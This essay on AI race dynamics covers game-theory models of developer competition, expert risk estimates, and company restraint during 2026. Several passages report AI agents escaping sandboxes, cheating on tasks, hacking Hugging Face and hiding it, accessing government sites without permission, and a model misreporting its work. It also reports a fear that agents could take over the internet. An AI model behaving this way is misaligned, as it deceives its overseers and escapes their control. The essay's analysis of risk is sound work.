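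Most formal models of an AI race leave out differences in belief. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and dangers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the cost of losing control as an objective fact and leaves differing beliefs to future work. Its model does let one side be ahead, which can matter as much as a difference in belief. In some cases the leader holds back while the laggard races, because cutting corners gives the laggard its only real chance of winning.

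### How hostility and information affect safety

Developers also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

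A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A second number, *μ*, measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If *μ* is large, the teams tend to be far apart in ability, so cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

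Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of finishing first rises by *ε* / *μ*. Beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *ε* × *s* × *e* / *μ*. But it has a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of a disaster, so the cut costs it *ε* / *n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

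*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

with a maximum of 1. Hostility and extra teams both reduce safety. If *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4 and run a 60% chance of disaster.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's level of safety, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*, and on the hostility between teams, *e*. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, which would also be its chance of success. If it let the leader win, its expected payoff would be *s* × (1 − *e*). The second team stays out of the contest as long as *s* is no more than *Δ* / *e*, so the leader picks exactly that level. With maximum hostility (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If it chose to be any safer, the second team would gain by overtaking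 it.

In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
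| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because teams that know where they stand can judge when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows nothing might already be far ahead, and cutting corners would then only endanger its win. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose, and a leader that can see a close rival has to cut corners to stay ahead.

Neither effect always holds. With two teams, *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at only 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability but 42% if both teams know both capabilities. More teams can also make a race safer when capability is private and matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

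Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real AI research was close to the case in their model where no team knows who is ahead, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. Developers now compare their models on the same public tests, so each has a better idea of who is ahead. But Rendall and colleagues point out that these tests are imprecise and often misleading, and that two states could reach different conclusions about who is stronger. That uncertainty might make developers more careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but in a crisis it could lead each state to believe it would win a war.

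The model is more useful for explaining why races are careless than for predicting whether anyone will race. No team in it can decline to build AI, and a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's success. The model therefore can't show a team fearing catastrophe enough to prefer stopping, as happens in the two-developer example when *L* passes 350. Roussel and colleagues drop the limit on how bad a disaster can be and find that a large enough cost can make a pause rational for both sides. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

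### The most optimistic developer decides

A feared technology might go ahead even without rivalry. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone and who can each act alone. They judge the same project independently, and each sometimes makes mistakes. If the project is a bad idea, most of them will see that, but it will still go ahead if just one of them overestimates its value. The more people there are, the more likely this is.

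If each of *N* people has a probability *m* of wrongly approving a harmful project, the probability that at least one of them approves it is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*

An unsafe AI system may be built even if no developer is greedy, reckless or biased, because one of them may wrongly conclude that it is safe. Suppose ten developers each independently have a 10% chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one of them builds the system is then 65%, compared with 10% for a single developer and 88% for twenty.

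Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Solar geoengineering poses the same problem. If twenty countries could each cool the planet and nineteen decided against it, the twentieth could still go ahead and affect everyone.

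The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions, a comparison Armstrong (2016) also uses in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. The highest bidder has probably paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less, so sensible bidders bid below their own estimate. By the same reasoning, a developer about to go ahead while all the others hold back should ask why they disagree, and require stronger evidence than it would if it were the only developer. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, the best rule for four people is that each acts only if they estimate the project's value to be at least one standard deviation of their error above zero.

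They also suggest sharing evidence, or leaving the decision to the group or to an institution such as a legislature. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would remove the curse, because the chance of a mistaken decision would no longer grow with the number of people able to act. Sharing evidence is harder for AI companies, whose evidence about a new system is often a trade secret, and even shared evidence may not produce agreement.

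Ten developers may be less dangerous than the formula implies because their errors are probably not independent. They read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so they will often be right or wrong together. The number of developers who could build the system matters too. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2020 McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Seth Baum counted 72 projects aimed at artificial general intelligence, in 37 countries, and that several of these projects dismissed safety concerns. But few of them could get enough compute to train a frontier model. If better algorithms eventually let all of them train one, the curse would be much harder to escape.

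Competition makes the curse worse because one developer who underestimates the danger can draw in rivals who judged it correctly. In the geoengineering example, the nineteen cautious countries have no reason to start spraying once the twentieth has begun, but cautious AI developers might have a reason to race once a rival does. They must then choose between joining the race and losing it, which raises the limit on *L* from 150 to 350 in the two-developer example.

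The same arithmetic applies to a treaty to restrain AI. If the treaty takes effect only when every country ratifies it, the least worried country can block it by underestimating its value, just as the least worried developer could go ahead with a dangerous AI project.

### Is AI an arms race at all?

In an ordinary arms race, two sides spend heavily on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but each would lose if it stopped. In a 2023 Time article, Grace argued that AI is different because the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing could be the losing move. She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint and that she could sprint more carefully than he would.

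Grace listed several facts that determine what kind of game AI developers are in, including how much a slower pace improves safety, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger grows when another party speeds up. The two-developer example has a number for each, and changing the numbers can turn a race into mutual restraint. So she is right that nobody should assume AI is a prisoner's dilemma. But her analogy does not rule out a race. Once Bob is running, the ice may break under everyone, whether or not anyone else runs. A developer who puts *L* at 200 can accept that the AI might win and still follow him.

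Grace replies that people can change the situation by talking, making commitments, checking whether others keep theirs, and lobbying governments for rules. She also argues that the people who are racing want different things from everyone else. Researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal whether Meta beats Microsoft, but most of the public has little reason to care and still faces the extra risk. A company's argument for racing therefore doesn't by itself show that society should let it race.

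Rivalry between states is harder to dismiss this way, because citizens do care which country is stronger. The case for a state race usually assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue, for three reasons, that they make a race self-defeating.

A race could lead to war. If a superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the work was finished. Such a large project would be hard to hide, so the leader could not rely on secrecy to prevent an attack. If the rival's spies could steal the technology, the leader would lose its lead, and if they could not, the rival would have more reason to attack.

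Katzke and Futerman also think a race would increase the risk of losing control. AI would have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive advantage, since slower progress would let others keep up. Such fast progress would leave the least time to develop methods of control, and losing control would be most dangerous if the system were strong enough to defeat any army.

Their last reason is that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States.

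Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race between well-informed states is an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it is more than about 11% sure that the other will. Katzke and Futerman therefore say that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the numbers are only illustrative. In the two-developer example with *L* at 200, the state would need to be 60% sure.

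The argument works only on people who accept its assumptions. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such leaders would have little reason to start a war over it, but they would also underestimate the danger of losing control, and might speed up AI development for ordinary economic or military gains. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, disputes the assumption of a decisive advantage. He thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. If he is right, a preventive war would make less sense, but there would also be less to gain from winning the race. Katzke and Futerman argue well against racing for a decisive advantage, but their case is weaker against a government that only wants a stronger economy, and they say little about companies.

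Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control is a reason for the United States to race, because a healthy lead would give it time to stop and work on safety before others caught up. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, since a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions without falling behind. But in their model, chance determines the lead. A country that races to build one may cause its rival to speed up, so the lead may never grow.

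Rendall and colleagues raise further doubts about Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then either frighten China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable losses. The American government would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would do what people want. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival is least likely to attack when it thinks it can still win, but the race is then too close for anyone to slow down.

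Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, but they worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. That is a serious concern in an assurance game. When *L* is 200, two developers will both hold back if each thinks the other is 70% likely to do so. If a rumour, even a false one, lowers that confidence to 50%, both will race.

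## Do those who decide about AI think the risk outweighs the reward?

Whether rivals race depends on how dangerous each thinks AI is, so a forecast about frontier AI needs evidence of what particular people believe. Company leaders decide what to build, but they need their boards' consent and their investors' money. Their staff can refuse to do the work. Governments could stop all the companies, and voters choose some of those governments. These groups would gain and lose different things from AI, so they could agree on the odds of a disaster and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

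### What each of them stands to gain

For the companies, most of the reward lies in the future. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026). *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) put its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion. A company that loses more than it takes in needs investors who expect large profits later. Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion. AI shares fell in September after the heads of the leading companies said that development should slow down.

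In terms of the earlier rule, the leaders and early investors of AI companies have about the same personal *h* as everyone else, because extinction would kill them too, but a much larger *r*. Someone who owned 1% of a trillion-dollar company would have $10 billion. Staff also share in the reward, though each has little power to stop the work. The researcher Jacob Coxon had more influence by publicly resigning from Anthropic in September, because his warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030 helped to start a national argument.

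A government would suffer almost at once from a slowdown in AI development. Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of American economic output next year, so a decision that hurt the AI companies would probably hurt the whole economy. A catastrophe might not happen until the president who allowed it had left office. Voters would share in any cures and cheaper goods, but many fear for their jobs.

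These interests make public statements hard to interpret. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* points out that the companies know most about their own systems and have a commercial interest in how governments regulate them. A company's warning might be sincere, or it might be an attempt to shape the rules. A warning is better evidence when the company loses something by giving it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September that safety concerns would delay the sale of its shares. That is more convincing than an essay, although a company might have other reasons to put off a sale.

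### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

The broadest evidence is a survey Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. They asked more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and the mean was above 10%, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher figures. The survey predates the events of 2026, which may have changed some researchers' minds.

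Several prominent researchers have since given estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk (Center for AI Safety, September 2026, *AISN #81*). The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, spoke of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, November 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

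These statements cover different outcomes and time periods. Hubinger and Irving estimated the chance that everyone dies, but people might survive the takeover that Christiano fears. Hubinger's figure covers ten years and Christiano's warning covers three, while Irving's figure has no deadline. Even one person's figures can differ. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In 2024 Hinton said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%.

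People who consider the danger negligible also have less reason to write essays about it, so individual statements probably make experts look more worried than they are. The survey is a better guide to what the typical researcher thinks. But it measures only *p*, the probability of harm, and *p* alone doesn't show whether someone thinks AI is worth building. Hubinger, for example, was still working at Anthropic when he gave his estimate.

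### How much risk would the benefits justify?

In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* each year, with a probability *δ* each year that it kills everyone. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

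*δ* × *v* < *g*

Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States today, because Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and each consume about $40,000 a year. He assumes that AI would raise growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. If the risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and society should stop at once.

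Jones says he made up the 1% and the 2%, but real estimates fall in the same range. The model's threshold is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year, which adds up to a 15% chance of extinction over a decade. Hubinger's "above 10%" could be above or below that 15%.

Even if the risk is 1% a year, society should not run the AI forever. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so *v* rises, and once it reaches 10, the risk is no longer worth taking. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds as much satisfaction as the last, and society should run the AI for 40 years. That would make people 55 times as rich if they survived, with a one in three chance that the AI would kill everyone. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much satisfaction as the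 one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk of extinction.

In a second version of the model, society chooses once whether to adopt AI, and all the extinction risk comes at the moment it does. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| What each doubling of consumption adds | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI also halves the death rate | AI makes consumption infinite, with no change in the death rate |
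|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Half as much as the last (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| A quarter as much as the last (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Infinite wealth makes little difference in the two lower rows, where satisfaction has a ceiling and Americans are already fairly close to it. Longer lives make a large difference, because a person can weigh extra years of life directly against the chance of dying early. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

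So two people who both accept the surveyed researchers' 10% can reach opposite conclusions. If *γ* is 2 or 3, AI that only makes people richer is not worth a 10% risk, but AI that also doubles their lifespan is. Much of the argument between people who want to race and people who want to stop may therefore be about medicine, even when it appears to be about the danger. Irving's 50% risk is worth taking in only two cases, both in the top row.

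In the model, the rich should also be more cautious than the poor, because they benefit less from extra consumption and lose more by dying. The founders of AI companies are already rich, so more money should hardly tempt them. If they think the risk is worth taking, they are more likely to be motivated by achievement, a longer life, or the belief that a rival would build the same thing less safely.

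Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, because it also prevents all future generations. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI has no effect on lifespans. But if AI halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk above 90% in one of Jones's examples, because all later generations would live longer too.

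That result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could have the longer lives a few decades later at a much lower risk, a society that cared about future generations should wait. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety research is still reducing the danger. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. His corrected code, released in 2025, shows that pausing for a time is best for some parameter values.

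Society could also spend money to reduce the risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's annual output per person. In his 2025 paper, Jones combined such figures with a range of guesses about how much spending could reduce the danger. The best level of spending averaged more than 8% of national output a year, even when he gave no weight to future generations. That is over three times what AI companies may spend on data centres and other capital next year. No government spends close to 8%. Jones finds that little spending is justified if the risk is low and the spending ineffective. Unless officials doubt that the money would help, their budgets suggest that they do not believe the risk is even 1%.

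### The deaths that delay would allow

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the case for going ahead in its starkest form. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine improves enormously. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would let them live another 1,400 years by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it lengthens the average life when

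(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to build advanced AI. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. Unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow, the best delay in his models is usually a few years at most. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system with human-level abilities, because they can then study the system itself. For many of the values he tries, the best plan is to build that system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. A developer with a rival close behind would find it hardest to pause at that point.

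The models also overestimate the deaths during a short wait. They assume a constant death rate, so an average of 40 remaining years means that 1 person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and 2.5% of people die each year, waiting a year saves lives only if it cuts the risk below about 18%. At the actual death rate, cutting it to just over 19% is enough. So safety research could progress much more slowly than Bostrom assumes and still justify another year's delay, at least at first.

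Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and leaves future generations to later work. On that basis, the old and the sick have more reason to hurry AI development than the young. Some people object to the whole approach. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, is among the people whose interests Bostrom counts, and he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

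### Would a halt ever end?

A delay is much easier to justify if development can restart afterwards. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, an essay published under the name wolajacy on 30 November 2026, argues that it probably could not. On this view, AI advances only because chips steadily improve and investment grows rapidly, and investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. If a pause broke that momentum, investors would leave, and only the slow improvement of chips would remain. The essay also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone alive today would die of something else.

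Katja Grace had taken the opposite view three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people will not forget about it, and an extremely long halt is unlikely. She compares worrying about such a halt to being on fire and refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little.

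Past restraint gives some support to both Grace and Bostrom. Biologists resumed work on recombinant DNA after seven months, and companies are returning to heritable gene editing now that they see a market. But Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and their government did not approve a bill to bring reactors back until 2025. That 38-year halt is short in the history of a species, but it is nearly as long as the 40 years that Bostrom's average person has left. Grace is probably right that humanity would not lose the benefits for good, but many people now alive could miss them, and for those people a long delay would differ little from a permanent ban.

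Bostrom lists an endless pause among the ways a halt could go wrong. He also lists the opposite danger, that chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause and AI would leap forward dangerously fast afterwards. These two outcomes are hard to combine, because the better the chips and algorithms became, the less money anyone would need to restart AI development. If the fear of a sudden leap is justified, there is much less reason to fear losing AI for ever.

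### What the public thinks, and what the incidents changed

American voters are worried about AI, but most do not want to give it up. In a September 2026 poll that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The pollster's own account, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Slightly less than half thought it highly important to compete with China. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In another September poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans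 wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

People can worry that AI threatens human survival and still think its benefits outweigh that threat. They can also tell a pollster they are concerned without giving anything up. The question about speed comes closer to measuring how people weigh risk against reward, because it offers a choice, and most Americans want delay. According to Quinnipiac, they also worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Better security and stricter access might satisfy someone with that fear without slowing AI development.

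All three polls came after a summer of incidents. In the most serious, a large group of AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their contained environment to cheat on their tasks. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and concealed what they were doing. Martin thinks this alarmed experts because OpenAI had effectively lost control of its technology. He also attributes the change in mood to Anthropic's report that some users had tried to get help with research that could lead to biological weapons, and to the accumulation of warnings from scientists as more people saw for themselves how capable AI was.

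The agents were unfamiliar and beyond their makers' control, which tends to make a hazard seem riskier. The incidents also gave better evidence than a laboratory demonstration could, because nobody had arranged for the agents to escape. But the incidents cannot have created the fear among researchers. Hinton gave his estimate of more than 50% two years earlier, and the best-known book calling for a halt came out in September 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year after the book's publication, presents the incidents as part of a danger the book had described. As with Chernobyl, people who already opposed the technology now had an accident to cite.

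Among the public, by contrast, the incidents may well have changed many minds. The size of the effect is unclear because the polls show what people thought in September, not how much their views had changed. Coxon resigned that same month, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appealed for a slower pace. Either event could have influenced opinion as much as the escaped agents did.

### What governments say

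President Donald Trump's public position changed considerably in two months. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*). That week he also declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

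Trump may have come to see more danger, or he may have been responding to the polls. In the AP-NORC survey, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, and midterm elections were due on 3 November. His public remarks don't show which it was because, as Sagan argued about nuclear decisions, leaders have an interest in how their choices look. Trump's condition about China is more informative. It means that he weighs American restraint against what a rival would do with the time, as Truman did with the hydrogen bomb, so he could become much more afraid of AI and still refuse to slow down alone.

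Two other American politicians, neither of whom holds office, have gone further. Former vice-president Kamala Harris called for federal oversight and international agreements, and Barack Obama wanted the public to have a say in how the technology develops.

The strongest official language in China appeared in a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The essay shows that the leadership is willing to see such warnings in print,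 but not that Chinese leaders think the danger exceeds the benefits, and the government has continued to promote AI.

### Too fast, not yet or never

People who say that AI is too risky may mean that development should slow down, that it should stop for now, or that nobody should ever build the most powerful systems. Only the last position means giving up the technology, and hardly anyone holds it. Bostrom points out that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

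Some researchers, including some who have worked inside the companies, think AI development should stop for now. It is hard to say how many, because surveys have asked researchers how likely a catastrophe is more often than what they would give up to avoid one. A researcher who puts the probability at 10% might want to stop at once, or might want to continue if they also expect AI to double human lifespans.

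The view that AI is moving too fast is much more widespread. Most American adults hold it, and so did the heads of the leading American AI companies in September. These executives have real power over what happens next, whereas Oppenheimer's committee never had such power over the hydrogen bomb. But they asked for a slower pace while still intending to build the technology. Martin writes that each company seems to see itself in a prisoner's dilemma, unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the others will too. The White House could give that assurance by law, but the president has accepted guardrails only in principle and has rejected strong regulation.

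## What have AI companies held back, and could one stop alone?

AI companies have voluntarily held back several models. The first well-known case was GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk, so at first it published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It published larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two students at Brown University had built and published their own model of the same size, which made the last part of OpenAI's nine-month delay largely pointless.

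In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was very good at finding security flaws in software. Those organisations could repair their own flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. This was a weak form of restraint, because Anthropic had already trained the model and could keep using it.

OpenAI went further that August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. OpenAI also slowed its releases, as Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*. OpenAI acted several weeks before the heads of the leading companies called for slower development, so their appeal can't explain the pause.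 But the pause was either short or incomplete, because by late September OpenAI was training advanced models that it could pause again.

### September 2026

Early in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for the whole industry to slow down.

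Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and it might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Second, he was alarmed that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

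Under the pacing he asked for, companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Now they had real misbehaviour to study, which raised the quasi-option value of waiting.

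Amodei's plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states, especially China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

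His rivals responded within hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models, wrote that "Dario is right." At 12:30 Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

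Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape the rules in their own favour.

Altman soon promised to admit outside evaluators as well. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). Altman added that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law.

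### What they did next

OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in the week of 21 September. It had just disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without permission. The company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

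On 28 September OpenAI also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help. But it was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

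GPT-6.1 Astra seems never to have reached the public. OpenAI released two smaller models with the same version number, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*), and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, names GPT-6 Astra as the new model's predecessor, which implies that OpenAI skipped a version. So the company gave up one model for good, but its customers had a newer one seven weeks after the announcement.

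Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it does what people want, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was a precaution and did not follow a security incident.

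Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research to make future models more capable.

| Case | What the company held back | For how long | Kind of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model | Nine months | Delayed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General access | No date set at the start | Limited |
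| OpenAI training, August 2026 | Frontier training | About five weeks at most | Delayed |
| OpenAI training, September 2026 | Training of its most advanced models | Until it trusted its safeguards | Delayed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The release | For good, but a newer model came out in seven weeks | One version forgone, its abilities delayed |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Delayed |
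| Anthropic's future frontier models | Use in research on capabilities | 14 days each | Delayed |

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore partly met Sacks's challenge, since both held something back before any law required it. But neither gave up a kind of AI that it knew how to build, and the delays were short. For comparison, the biologists who halted work on recombinant DNA in 1974 waited about seven months.

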